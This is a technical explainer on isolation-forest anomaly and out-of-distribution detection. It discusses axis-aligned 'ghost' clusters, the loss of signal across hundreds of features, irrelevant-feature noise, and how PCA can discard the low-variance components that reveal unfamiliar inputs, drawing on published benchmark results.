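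The ordinary forest detects clustered anomalies better than some other detectors do. Szalai and Horváth tested several detectors on artificial data in which the anomalies formed one tight cluster. The forest's AUROC was 0.956, while a nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.002. Each anomaly had many close neighbours among the other anomalies, so the nearest-neighbour detector ranked almost all of them as more normal than the rest of the data.

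SCiForest, the method that introduced the range rule, was designed for clustered anomalies. It cuts the data with sloping planes that combine several features, and looks for planes that separate the groups well instead of accepting any random cut.

### Cuts parallel to the axes

Each split in an ordinary forest tests one feature, so every cut runs parallel to the axes. Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018) showed the effect in *Extended Isolation Forest* by mapping scores across two-dimensional data. Scores should rise equally in every direction from a round cluster centred on (0, 0), but bands of lower scores extended from the cluster along both axes. An input near (4, 0) can therefore look more normal than one near (3, 3), although they are about equally far from the centre.

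With two clusters, at (0, 10) and (10, 0), the bands crossed near (0, 0) and (10, 10). Both places were empty, but their scores were low enough to look like extra clusters, which Hariri and colleagues call "ghost" clusters. When the data followed a wave, the forest gave low scores to most of the rectangle around it, including the empty spaces between the wave's peaks.

A ghost cluster appears at (0, 0) because only some of a tree's splits help to isolate an input there. An early split usually separates the two real clusters, and the input goes with one of them, say the cluster at (0, 10). Later splits on the vertical feature help to isolate the input by sending it to the outer side, but splits on the horizontal feature do not help, because the input's horizontal value is in the middle of the cluster. The input (10, 0) in the four-point example gets an ordinary score for the same reason.

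An OOD input to a classifier can fall in a ghost cluster by combining a value typical of one class with a value typical of another. Suppose a table of patients contains children and adults, and the children are shorter and have lower blood pressure. A record with a child's height and an adult's blood pressure falls in a ghost cluster.

One of the two repairs Hariri and colleagues propose is to rotate each tree's subsample by a random angle before building the tree. Every tree still has bands, but they point in different directions, so they largely average out. The forest has to store each rotation and apply it to every new input, and with more than two features there is no single obvious way to choose a rotation. *Detecting Anomalies Using Rotated Isolation Forest* (Monemizadeh and Kiani, 2025) also uses rotation to address ghost clusters.

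Hariri and colleagues prefer a repair called the Extended Isolation Forest, which gives each cut a random slope, so a split tests a weighted sum of features instead of a single one. They found that scores varied much less than with the ordinary forest among points that should have scored the same, such as points on a circle around a round cluster. Computing time was about the same. Unlike a single-feature split, a weighted sum is affected by the features' units, so the user has to rescale the features first.

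Sloping cuts are still straight, which limits what they can separate. *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of anomalies inside a ring of normal points. No single straight cut can separate these anomalies from the ring. Isolating them takes several cuts, so their path lengths are much like those of normal points.

Xu and colleagues' method passes the data through many small neural networks with random, untrained weights and builds ordinary isolation trees on the features each network produces. A straight cut through these features corresponds to a curved cut through the original data, and in some of the new feature sets the anomalies are no longer surrounded by normal points. The method also adjusts the score for how far a point lies from each split value. Xu and colleagues report significantly better detection than the ordinary and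 extended forests on tables, graphs and time series. Li and colleagues' skin-lesion filter has almost the same name but uses a trained network and ordinary forests.

RIFT, Szalai and Horváth's detector, replaces random cuts with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network joining the training points. It scores a point by adding up the apparent sizes of the tree's links as seen from that point. A low total indicates an anomaly, as a short path does in an isolation forest. The tree has no preferred direction, so the scores show no bands along the axes.

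For large datasets, RIFT builds many small networks from random subsamples and joins each new input to its nearest training point, so the input's distance beyond the edge of the training data affects its total. With the training values 1 to 5, an input of 1,000 gets a total of about 1.00, compared with 2.08 for the training value 5.

Szalai and Horváth compared RIFT with the ordinary forest on three artificial datasets and on ADBench, a collection of real benchmark datasets:

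| Test | Isolation forest AUROC | RIFT AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two clusters at right angles | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| One sparse and one dense cluster | 0.961 | 0.982 |
| Anomalies in one tight cluster | 0.956 | 0.993 |
| Smaller ADBench datasets, mean | 0.7561 | 0.7526 |
| All ADBench datasets, mean | 0.7632 | 0.7634 |

The last row uses the version of RIFT with many small networks, and the others use a single network. RIFT did better than the forest on all three artificial datasets, but the two were practically tied on real data. RIFT's clearest advantage there was consistency across random seeds. The AUROC of the version with many networks varied by about 0.1% of its mean, compared with 2% for the forest.

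The bands may therefore harm detection less in practice than the maps suggest. Sternby and colleagues saw similar bands in their method when they limited the depth of its trees, but the bands seemed to have little effect on its detection results. However, benchmarks may understate the problem for a filter, because their anomalies do not necessarily fall in the empty regions between a classifier's classes.

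## What happens to the score when there are hundreds of features?

An isolation forest can run on hundreds of features with almost no extra computation, but its scores often become less informative. If only a few features make an input strange, few of the forest's splits will test them. An input that is slightly strange in every feature can also get almost the same score as an ordinary one. The two problems need separate treatment because either can occur without the other.

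The exact path-length formula covers only a single feature, so it does not apply when there are hundreds. Szalai and Horváth note that the number of cases in an exact calculation grows rapidly with the number of features.

### How often does a tree test the right feature?

With the usual settings, a path has at most eight splits, and each split uses a feature picked at random. If there are d features, the chance that a path tests one particular feature at least once is at most:

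1 − (1 − 1/d)^8

The chance that a path of eight splits uses a particular feature at least once is 34% with 20 features and 1% with 768, a common size for a language model's feature vector. Many paths end before the eighth split, so the true figures are somewhat lower.

Suppose an input is extremely abnormal in one of 768 features and ordinary in the rest. In a forest of 100 trees, only about one tree will test that feature on the input's path, and there is a 35% chance that none will. Even if that tree isolates the input with a single split, instead of the typical 10.25, the average path length falls by only about 0.1. The score rises from 0.500 to 0.503, which is too small a change to distinguish from the chance variation between forests. More trees would reduce that variation but would not make the rise larger.

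An isolation forest works much better when many features are abnormal. If a tenth of them are, the chance of testing at least one abnormal feature is 57%, whether there are 2 out of 20 or 77 out of 768. The fraction of abnormal features therefore matters more than the total number of features.

Results on real data fit this. *AIDA* reports that the forest had an AUROC of 0.999 on Musk, a chemistry dataset with 166 features. On Arrhythmia, a set of heart recordings with 274 features, its AUROC was 0.804, as good as any other detector in the comparison. The anomalies in both datasets probably affect many features at once.

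### Anomalies that show only in combination

Some inputs are ordinary in each feature and unusual only in a combination of features, like the patient with a child's height and an adult's blood pressure. To isolate such an input because of that combination, a path has to test every feature in it. *AIDA* proves in an appendix that the chance of this falls as d^(−r), where r is the number of features in the combination.

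The proof works backwards from the first useful split. Let p(r, h) be the chance that h splits pick all r features at least once. For one feature, p(1, h) = 1 − (1 − 1/d)^h, as above. For more than one, each split has a chance of r/d of picking some feature in the combination, so the first such pick happens at split i with probability (r/d)(1 − r/d)^(i−1). The other r − 1 features then have to turn up in the remaining h − i splits. Adding up the possibilities gives:

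p(r, h) = Σ (r/d) · (1 − r/d)^(i−1) · p(r − 1, h − i), for i from 1 to h

When d is large, p(1, h) is close to h/d, and each extra feature in the combination contributes another factor of 1/d. Doubling the number of features therefore halves the chance of testing a single feature, but cuts it to a quarter for a pair and an eighth for a group of three. For paths of eight splits, the formula gives:

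| Total features | One particular feature | Both of a pair | All of a group of three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 57% | 31% | 15% |
| 20 | 34% | 10% | 2.9% |
| 100 | 7.7% | 0.53% | 0.03% |
| 768 | 1.0% | 0.009% | 0.00007% |

The proof assumes that the anomaly stands out in only one combination of features and looks ordinary in any smaller set. This is close to a worst case, since an input that is strange in many combinations is much easier to find. But the proof also assumes that the forest detects the anomaly as soon as a path has tested the whole combination. In practice, the split values must fall in the right places too, so this second assumption makes the table's figures optimistic.

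Deeper trees would raise these chances, but *AIDA* points out that most of the information about outliers comes from the first few splits. Giving each tree its own random subset of features, which scikit-learn allows, doesn't help either. If each tree gets ten of 100 features, the chance of testing both features of a pair falls from 0.53% to 0.28%, because most trees never receive both.

The same paper tests the forest on 21 artificial datasets of 1,000 points each. The outliers stand out only in certain combinations of two to five features. The table gives the average AUROC over the three datasets with each number of features. The AIDA detector applies isolation to a point's distances from other points, so it uses many features at once.

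| Features | Isolation forest | AIDA, best version | Average distance to nearest neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The forest does worst at every size, but no detector does well with 100 features. The distance-based detectors fail for a different reason: dozens of irrelevant features contribute to every distance and outweigh the few that matter.

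### White elephants and irrelevant features

In *PIDForest*, Gopalan, Sharan and Wieder (2019) use a table of all the animals on Earth to explain the problem. White elephants are very rare, but there are plenty of elephants and white animals. Isolating a white elephant quickly requires splits on both species and colour, but a forest that chooses features at random will often split on weight or age instead.

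They conclude that a point gets a high score only if it lies in so many sparse regions that random splits often find one. A single sparse region is not enough, and an analyst can't always solve this by deleting irrelevant features beforehand, because detecting different anomalies takes different features. For example, weight helps to detect an unusually large elephant but is little help with a white one.

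Gopalan and colleagues measured the effect by adding 50 features of random noise to two medical datasets with six features each. A path of eight splits then tested a real feature less than once on average, down from eight times.

| Dataset and detector | AUROC with 6 features | AUROC with 50 noise features added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thyroid, isolation forest | 0.819 | 0.641 |
| Thyroid, PIDForest | 0.876 | 0.751 |
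| Mammography, isolation forest | 0.862 | 0.722 |
| Mammography, PIDForest | 0.840 | 0.829 |

The PIDForest detector chooses the feature and split values that best separate sparse regions from dense ones, so it seldom splits on noise. It scores a point by how sparse the leaf it falls in is, rather than by path length.

Another test used two informative features and up to 19 noise features, and counted the 100 least likely of 1,000 points as anomalies. With six noise features, the isolation forest's choice of the 100 most anomalous points was already no better than random. About 90% of eight-split paths would still test at least one informative feature, so the chance of missing both does not fully explain this result. But many of these anomalies were probably only slightly more extreme than their neighbours, so a single split on an informative feature did little to isolate them. Splits on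 noise features also shortened the paths of ordinary points near the edge of a noise feature's range.

PIDForest did not keep its advantage in broader testing. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (Diop, 2026) compared detectors on 47 ADBench datasets with between 3 and 1,555 features. The isolation forest had a mean AUROC of 0.762 and PIDForest had 0.750. Choosing splits carefully seems to help when most features are noise, but many real datasets may not have that much noise.

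### When all points look equally isolated

The forest can also struggle when no feature is irrelevant. Angiulli (2019), in *CFOF*, generated sets of 1,000 points with independent features and increased the number of features from 1 to 10,000. With the usual settings, the forest's average score hardly changed, but the scores moved closer together. Their standard deviation fell from 10.3% of the mean with one feature to 1.8% with 10,000.

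With 10 features, points far from the centre got higher scores. With 10,000, the score was almost independent of distance from the centre.

Much of this is due to averaging. When features are independent, nearly every point has extreme values in some features and ordinary values in others. Over many trees, each point is tested on a broad mix of both, so the points end up with similar average path lengths. The small differences at 10,000 features are probably mostly due to randomness in how the trees were built.

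The points also become more alike in their distance from the centre. For normally distributed data with 10 features, the farthest of 1,000 points is typically about 75% farther from the centre than the average point. With 10,000 features, it is only about 2% farther. All the points then lie close to the surface of a sphere, and cuts parallel to the axes are a poor way to find the ones slightly outside it.

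Angiulli also marked the 5% of points farthest from the centre as outliers and measured how well the forest found them. Its AUROC fell from 0.979 with 10 features to 0.578 with 10,000. Most of the other detectors still did well, so the data contained enough information to find the outliers.

However, a point 2% farther out than average is a very mild outlier. In a version with two clusters, Angiulli moved the outliers another 20% away from their cluster's centre, which changes all their features a little. The forest's AUROC was then 0.760 with 10 features and 0.737 with 10,000. Without the move, it was close to chance in high dimensions. The forest can therefore work with thousands of features if the anomaly affects enough of them strongly enough.

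### Are a neural network's features an easier case?

Independent features are harder for an isolation forest than the hidden features of a neural network, which tend to be correlated. If 768 features all reflect 20 underlying properties of an image, a change in one property alters many features at once, so a random split is far more likely to test an altered feature than if only one had changed. If all 768 features were copies of the same feature, the forest would behave exactly as if there were only one.

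Angiulli makes a similar point about degrees of freedom, the number of independent quantities needed to describe the data. Scores bunch together when that number is large, regardless of the number of columns. Correlation between features lessens the bunching only if it substantially reduces the degrees of freedom. Repeating the test on normally distributed data with random correlations gave very similar results, presumably because the data still varied in thousands of directions.

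Real data can also produce tightly packed scores. Angiulli ran the forest on six datasets with between 128 and 20,531 features, including handwritten digits, spoken letters and gene activity. For each dataset, he divided the standard deviation of the top 10% of scores by the median score. The result was between 0.008 and 0.015 on five of them. On the sixth, sensor readings from people doing sports, it was 0.154, but it fell to 0.013 when each feature was rescaled. Rescaling should not affect an isolation forest, so the higher figure is hard to interpret.

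Tightly packed scores can still be usable, because an operator can set a threshold at 0.512 as easily as at 0.6. They become a problem when the real differences between inputs are smaller than the chance variation in the scores. A filter on a network's features may therefore need more than 100 trees. More trees would make small differences in score more reliable, but would not recover information that the splits rarely pick up.

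An isolation forest can also miss small changes spread over many features. *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets* (2026) includes monitoring data with thousands of features, in which the test data had gradually drifted from the training data. Neural detectors that reconstruct their input raised many false alarms as small errors added up across the features. The isolation forest flagged less, because a smooth shift of the whole dataset has little effect on path lengths. This helps if the drift is harmless, but the same drift may make a classifier less accurate without any warning from the filter.

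### Noise harms some detectors even more

Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015) found in *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* that the isolation forest handles irrelevant features better than its competitors. They built 25,685 test datasets from 19 public datasets and a synthetic one, and ran eight detectors on each. They treated some classes or values as normal and others as anomalous. The public datasets had at least 1,000 records and at most 200 features. The tests varied how common the anomalies were, how tightly they clustered and how hard they were to tell from normal points.

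They also varied the number of irrelevant features. They made each one by copying a real feature and replacing every record's value with one drawn at random from that feature's values. The new feature had the same distribution as the original but contained no information about which records were anomalous. At the highest level, they added enough irrelevant features to double the average distance between points. Distance grows with the square root of the number of features, so the data then had about four times as many features as before, three quarters of them irrelevant.

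Emmott and colleagues averaged the results on a log-odds scale. Converted back to AUROC, the averages for six of the detectors are:

| Detector | No added noise | About three quarters noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Angle-based detector | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Gaussian mixtures | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Isolation forest | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.76 | 0.65 |
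| One-class support vector machine | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The isolation forest rose from fourth place to first, and it led by more in the noisy tests than in the study as a whole. Emmott and colleagues therefore recommend it when there are many features of unknown quality. When the features are known to be relevant, they prefer density estimates or the angle-based detector.

But the forest's own AUROC still fell by about 0.10, and the true loss was probably larger because the averages leave out every test dataset on which no detector clearly beat guessing. This rule excluded 31% of the datasets without added noise and 52% of those with the most noise, so the noisy average comes from the easier half.

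The forest's settings also helped somewhat. Emmott and colleagues found that 2,048 points per tree worked better than the usual 256, and used the larger number wherever a dataset was large enough. Under the usual rule for the height limit, this allows 11 splits on a path instead of eight. With a quarter of the features real, 96% of 11-split paths would test at least one real feature.

### Why the studies disagree

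Much of the disagreement comes from comparing relative performance with absolute performance. Emmott and colleagues show that the forest loses less accuracy than many other detectors when noise is added, but Gopalan and colleagues show that it can still lose a lot. An AUROC of 0.69 can be the best in a comparison and still be too low for a useful filter.

The share of noise features also differs between studies. In the noisiest tests by Emmott and colleagues, about a quarter of the features were real, compared with 6 of the 56 in the medical datasets that Gopalan and colleagues used. ADBench's test is milder. It adds up to half as many noise features as real ones, so at least two thirds of the features are real. *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (2026), which repeats that test, reports that ADBench found AUROC losses of up to about 10% for unsupervised detectors.

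The kind of anomaly also matters. Records from a different class often differ in several features, and a split on any one of them can help isolate the record. The hidden outliers in the *AIDA* tests are harder to isolate because a path must test the whole combination of features.

The ranking of the detectors depends on the scale of the noise. On the mammography data, the 50 noise features cut the AUROC of a nearest-neighbour detector only from 0.839 to 0.817, a much smaller loss than the forest's. The noise features ranged from 0 to 1. A feature with a small range adds little to a distance if the real features vary more, but an isolation forest picks it as often as any other feature. When Gopalan and colleagues made the noise five times as wide in their artificial data, the nearest-neighbour detector did much worse. Emmott and colleagues gave their noise features the same spread as real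 ones, which put distance-based detectors at a greater disadvantage.

Researchers have tried to reduce the damage by changing what the forest splits on. In *Robust Isolation Forest using Soft Sparse Random Projection and Valley Emphasis Method* (2025), splitting on random mixtures of a few features worked better on many datasets than mixing all of them, because irrelevant features had less influence. Principal component analysis instead replaces the features before the forest uses them. This can raise the share of useful features, but it can also remove the ones that reveal an anomaly.

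## Why is PCA applied first, and when does it remove the evidence?

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces a set of features with components, each a weighted sum of the original features. Developers often run it before an isolation forest so that the forest has fewer features to choose among. *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) does this with language-model features. But PCA keeps the components along which the normal data vary most, so it can discard a direction in which normal data hardly vary and an unfamiliar input stands out.

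### How PCA works

PCA takes five steps:

1. Subtract each feature's training average, so that the data are centred on zero.
2. Find the direction along which the centred data have the greatest variance. This is the first component.
3. Among the directions at right angles to those already found, take the one with the greatest variance. Repeat until there are as many components as features.
4. Describe each point by its position along these directions.
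5. Keep the first k positions and drop the rest.

Software computes all the directions at once, as the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. If μ is the training average and the columns of U are the first k directions, the new features of an input x are Uᵀ(x − μ). New inputs are transformed with the same μ and U.

The first four steps lose no information, because they only shift and rotate the data. All the loss happens in the fifth.

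Unlike an isolation forest, PCA depends on the features' units. Suppose a table of patients has blood pressures with a standard deviation of 15 and heights with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. Height then accounts for about 0.004% of the total variance, so PCA will probably drop it. If height were measured in centimetres, it would account for 31%. Developers therefore usually divide each feature by its standard deviation before applying PCA.

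### What a forest gains from it

With fewer features to choose among, each one gets a larger share of the splits. This helps if the dropped components were mostly noise.

PCA also merges correlated features. If 50 columns all reflect the brightness of an image, a forest splits on brightness 50 times as often as on a property with a single column. PCA gathers most of this shared variation into one component, which gets no more splits than any other. But this also makes an image with strange brightness harder to isolate, because only one column now reflects brightness instead of 50.

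The third benefit is that PCA rotates the data to suit the forest's cuts, which are parallel to the axes. Such cuts fit a long, thin diagonal cloud of points badly. After the rotation, the cloud lies along an axis, and a single cut can separate a point beside it.

A single rotation changes the direction of the forest's bands of low scores but does not remove them. A round cluster also has no preferred direction for PCA to find. Hariri and colleagues trained forests on 2,000 points from one round cluster and added 200 anomalies. The ordinary forest had an AUROC of 0.919, and their version with randomly sloping cuts had 0.999. A single PCA rotation would probably have left the ordinary forest close to 0.919.

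### How the input (1, −1) disappears

Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in normal data, and their correlation is 0.98, so they are nearly equal. The input (1, −1) is ordinary in each feature, since about a third of normal values lie further from the mean. But no normal point has one feature near 1 and the other near −1.

PCA gives the following components:

| Component | Formula | Variance | Standard deviation | Value for (1, −1) |
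| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | (x₁ + x₂)/√2 | 1.98 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Second | (x₁ − x₂)/√2 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 1.41 |

The input (1, −1) lies ten standard deviations from the mean on the second component but exactly at the mean on the first. The first component holds 99% of the variance, so a developer who keeps enough components to cover 95% keeps only that one. PCA then maps (1, −1) and (0, 0) to the same point, and the filter gives them the same score.

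A forest fitted on the first component alone would give this input one of the lowest possible scores. For 256 normally distributed training values, the one-feature formula gives an expected path of roughly 12.5 splits at the centre, which is a score of about 0.43. On the second component alone, the input would follow the same path as the most extreme training value, about four splits, and score about 0.77. A forest fitted on both components gives a score in between, because isolating a central point takes many splits on the first component.

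With only two features, the forest can also catch this input without PCA. A split on the first feature can group it with points that are high on both features, and its second feature is then lower than all of theirs. With 100 features, however, few paths test both features in the pair. If the rotation puts the difference between them on a single component, a path needs to test only that component.

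*Improved histogram-based anomaly detector with the extended principal component features* (Aryal, Agrahari Baniya and Santosh, 2019) uses a similar picture to warn against dropping low-variance components. It shows a data point that looks normal on both original axes but is an obvious outlier on the second principal component.

A forest picks each kept component equally often, whatever its variance. The second component here holds 1% of the variance, but it would get half the splits if it were kept and none if it were dropped. The choice of k therefore matters more for a forest than for a detector based on ordinary distance, to which a low-variance component contributes little anyway. Some PCA software can rescale the components to equal variance, but this makes no difference to a forest.

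### Evidence that low-variance components matter

Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, tested this on MVTec AD, a collection of photographs for industrial inspection with 15 categories of objects and textures. They took hidden features from a network trained on ordinary photographs, fitted one bell-shaped cloud to the normal images of each category, and scored new images by Mahalanobis distance. They then repeated the test with only some of the components. At the network level that worked best, which has 272 features, the results were:

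| Components kept | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| All | 0.967 |
| The first ones, holding 99% of the variance | 0.934 |
| The first ones, holding 95% of the variance | 0.871 |
| Only the last ones, holding 1% of the variance | 0.961 |
| Only the last ones, holding 0.01% of the variance | 0.896 |

The setting in the last row used fewer than 16 components on average and still performed better than the one that kept 95% of the variance. Rippel and colleagues conclude that the features that reveal a defect often barely change between normal images.

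*A Multi-Scale A Contrario method for Unsupervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2021) applied PCA to five industrial images. The first components captured overall colour and texture. A defect that was very hard to see in any of the raw images stood out in the last three components.

A scratch on a metal part is not the same as a new class, but Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found a similar effect with a classifier. Their network classified CIFAR-10 photographs, and the OOD inputs were photographs of house numbers. They split its 512 final features into the first nine components and the other 503:

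| Components used | Classification accuracy | AUROC for OOD inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 512 | 94.1% | 0.939 |
| 1 to 9 | 94.1% | 0.881 |
| 10 to 512 | 20.5% | 0.941 |

The first nine components were enough to classify the photographs, probably because the averages of ten classes span at most nine dimensions. The other 503 were almost useless for classification but worked slightly better than all 512 for detecting OOD inputs. Normal photographs vary little on those 503 components, and the house numbers varied more.

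Both studies used Mahalanobis distance, so their results may not fully carry over to a forest. The squared distance is the sum, over all 503 components, of the input's squared position divided by the component's variance. It weights minor and major components equally, as a forest does, but it also adds up small deviations across all of them. A forest tests at most eight components on any path, so it may miss a signal made up of small deviations on hundreds of components.

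### Evidence for dropping them

Low-variance components can also hold noise that makes normal inputs look strange. In another test, Rippel and colleagues used a smaller network and set a threshold that should have flagged 4.6% of normal images. With all components, it flagged 19.3% of normal images and caught 84% of defects. Keeping only the components with the top 99% of the variance lowered these figures to 10.1% and 71%, while keeping only those with the last 1% raised them to 29.8% and 89%. A small variance is hard to estimate from limited data, and an underestimate makes ordinary new images look extreme.

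*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for dropping low-variance components. The study projected a classifier's features onto the high-variance components, mapped them back to the original space and ran existing detectors on the result. With convolutional networks trained from scratch, the projection improved the Mahalanobis detector in 50 of 64 comparisons. It also improved three other detectors that use the geometry of the features, each in 70–80% of comparisons.

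The outcome depended on the network. In the study's convolutional networks, each class had contracted tightly around its average, so a few shared directions described the data well. The other networks were vision transformers, trained first on a large image collection and then fine-tuned. On those, some of the best detectors measured what lay outside the main components. None of the 22 detectors in the study was an isolation forest.

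Mahalanobis distance did very well in the two studies from 2020, but it can fail badly. *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports an average AUROC of 0.555 for it on a standard ImageNet classifier, barely better than guessing. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that rescaling each feature vector to the same length fixes much of this problem. So even if the minor components carry a usable signal in one network, they may not in another.

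### How little of this concerns forests

Few studies directly compare an isolation forest with and without PCA on the same features. The closest ones also change something else.

Aryal and colleagues trained their detectors on half of the normal records and tested them on the other half plus the anomalies, much as one would test a filter. For each feature, their own detector counts the training values near the input's value. Adding all the principal components to the original features raised this detector's mean AUROC over 15 datasets from 0.800 to 0.866. An isolation forest on the original features scored 0.810. Using the components alone gave the worst results on many datasets, and adding only those that held 95% of the variance was often worse than adding them all.

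This detector probably gains more from PCA than a forest would, because it cannot combine features at all. The results still suggest adding PCA components to the original features instead of replacing them. The drawback for a forest is that doubling the number of features halves each one's share of the splits.

*Randomized PCA Forest for Unsupervised Outlier Detection* (2025) builds trees that use PCA in place of randomly chosen features. With few trees, this method generally beat the isolation forest, most clearly on Arrhythmia, a dataset of heart recordings with 274 features. But the method also differs in how it scores points, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from PCA.

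*Functional Isolation Forest* (2019) includes an experiment that keeps the forest fixed and changes only the axes, though the new axes come from Fourier and wavelet functions, which describe a curve as a sum of standard waves, rather than from PCA. On one set of heartbeat recordings, AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.72 depending on which functions were used, but on data from a walking robot it stayed between 0.95 and 0.98.

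### Random projections

A random projection replaces the features with randomly weighted sums of them. Unlike PCA, it doesn't favour directions of high variance. In a sparse version, most of the weights are zero, so each sum mixes only a few features.

Kang and Kim compared several such forests on 24 datasets in *Robust Isolation Forest using Soft Sparse Random Projection and Valley Emphasis Method*, averaging 20 runs of each. The ordinary forest had a mean AUROC of 0.808, compared with 0.798 for a forest that splits on random mixtures of all the features and 0.801 for one that uses sparse mixtures.

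These similar averages hide large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | Ordinary forest | Mixtures of all features | Sparse mixtures | Original features and mixtures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thyroid records (Annthyroid) | 0.815 | 0.684 | 0.759 | 0.913 |
| Forest cover | 0.874 | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.868 |
| Heart monitoring (Cardio) | 0.923 | 0.934 | 0.930 | 0.855 |
| Mean of all 24 | 0.808 | 0.798 | 0.801 | 0.832 |

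Kang and Kim point out that some anomalies separate more clearly on an original feature and others on a mixture of features, and that without labels a developer cannot tell which to expect. Their method, in the last column, lets each tree use both kinds of feature. It also chooses split values more carefully and changes how the path length grows, so the larger set of features may explain only part of its lead.

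### Selecting features instead of rotating them

Another option is to keep the original features but use only the most promising ones. Liu, Ting and Zhou did this for the isolation forest, ranking features by their kurtosis. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a value's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. It is 3 for a normal distribution and rises sharply when a few values lie far from the mean.

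Yang, Singh and Lee (2019), in *Isolation-Based Feature Selection for Unsupervised Outlier Detection*, show why kurtosis can work better than variance. They generated 100 values for each of three features. One was normally distributed (kurtosis 3.3), one had four outliers on one side (13.1), and one had four on each side (9.5). Kurtosis therefore ranked the feature without outliers last, but variance ranked it first after they rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1.

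Their own method ranks features while building an isolation forest. It gives a split a high score if it separates a few points from many, but lowers the score if the split value is near the end of the feature's range, where an uneven division is expected. A split halfway along the range that cuts off 1% of the points scores 0.92 out of 1, while one that divides the points equally scores 0. The feature's rank comes from averaging these scores, with more weight for splits that involve more points.

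They tested the rankings on 14 datasets by adding features one at a time, best first, and recording the highest AUROC. Averaged over the datasets, the forest's best results were nearly the same for every ranking:

| Ranking method | Mean of the forest's best AUROCs |
| --- | --- |
| Kurtosis | 0.870 |
| Laplacian score, which favours features that preserve local structure | 0.866 |
| Isolation-based | 0.862 |
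| Variance | 0.859 |

These figures are optimistic because finding the best number of features required knowing which records were anomalies. The isolation-based ranking sometimes needed far fewer features than kurtosis. On Arrhythmia, it reached an AUROC of 0.8 with its first 15 features, while kurtosis needed 139.

Both rankings favour features in which the training data already contain outliers. This suits outlier detection better than screening, because a filter's training data should contain few outliers, and the favoured features may be those with rare but legitimate values. Neither ranking would find the (1, −1) input, because its value in each feature is ordinary. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2020) add, in *Outlier Detection Ensemble with Embedded Feature Selection*, that selecting features separately from scoring can leave the detector with features that don't suit it.

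### Scoring what PCA drops

A developer can drop components from the forest and still use them in a second score. The reconstruction error measures how far an input lies from its nearest match in the space of the kept components:

e(x) = ‖(x − μ) − UUᵀ(x − μ)‖²

This error equals the sum of the squared positions on the dropped components. In the two-feature example with only the first component kept, normal points have an average error of 0.02, while the input (1, −1) has an error of 2. The forest still treats this input as ordinary because it lies at the centre of the kept component, but the error provides a second score that shows it is unusual.

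The reconstruction error should have its own threshold. If it were added to the forest as a feature alongside the k principal components, only about one split in k + 1 would use it, and the forest's score would stop rising once the error exceeded the largest value in the training data.

Studies disagree about how well the reconstruction error works alone. Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo, in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (2020), found it very effective on images. Guan and colleagues found that the errors of familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped heavily on ImageNet. They explain that the unsquared error is the length of the centred feature vector multiplied by the sine of its angle to the space of kept components. Unfamiliar images had larger angles, as expected, but familiar images had longer vectors, so the two effects largely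 cancelled out.

Dividing the unsquared error by the length of the original feature vector reduced this problem. The corrected error was still weak alone, so Guan and colleagues combined it with other scores. One was ReAct, which caps unusually large feature values before scoring an input from the classifier's raw class scores. Combining the two raised ReAct's average AUROC from 0.930 to 0.958 and its catch rate at 95% acceptance from 69% to 81%. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) replaces the straight directions with curved ones, and outperformed these combinations on almost all of the same test sets. Neither study used a forest, but the corrected error could be combined with a forest's score in the same way.

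### Choosing k and checking it

A common rule is to keep enough components to explain 90%, 95% or 99% of the variance. This is a reasonable way to compress data, but the percentage doesn't show which unfamiliar inputs will remain detectable. On one CIFAR-10 network, Guan and colleagues kept about 90% of the variance with nine of 512 components. Kamoi and Kobayashi got their worst detection result with the same number of components.

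The rule is safer when the dropped components still count towards a score. *SubspaceAD* (2026) keeps enough components to cover most of the normal variation and uses the reconstruction error as its anomaly score. *Heuristic Hyperparameter Choice for Image Anomaly Detection* (Jiang, Bertoldo and Decencière, 2023) instead keeps only low-variance components and proposes rules of thumb for using as few as possible.

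Stray records in the training data can also change which components come first. In the two-feature example, a single corrupt record at (50, −50) among 1,000 would raise the variance of the second component from 0.02 to about 5, moving it ahead of the first. *CoMadOut* (Lohrer, Kazempour and colleagues, 2022) reduces this effect by calculating the directions from medians instead of means. A developer should at least look at the points with the most extreme positions on each component before choosing k.

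Held-out in-distribution data can show whether the minor components are reliable. The developer fits the scaling, PCA and forest on the training data, then compares each component's variance on the training and held-out sets. If a component varies much more on the held-out set, many familiar inputs will fall beyond its training range and get high scores. Dropping that component will probably reduce false alarms.

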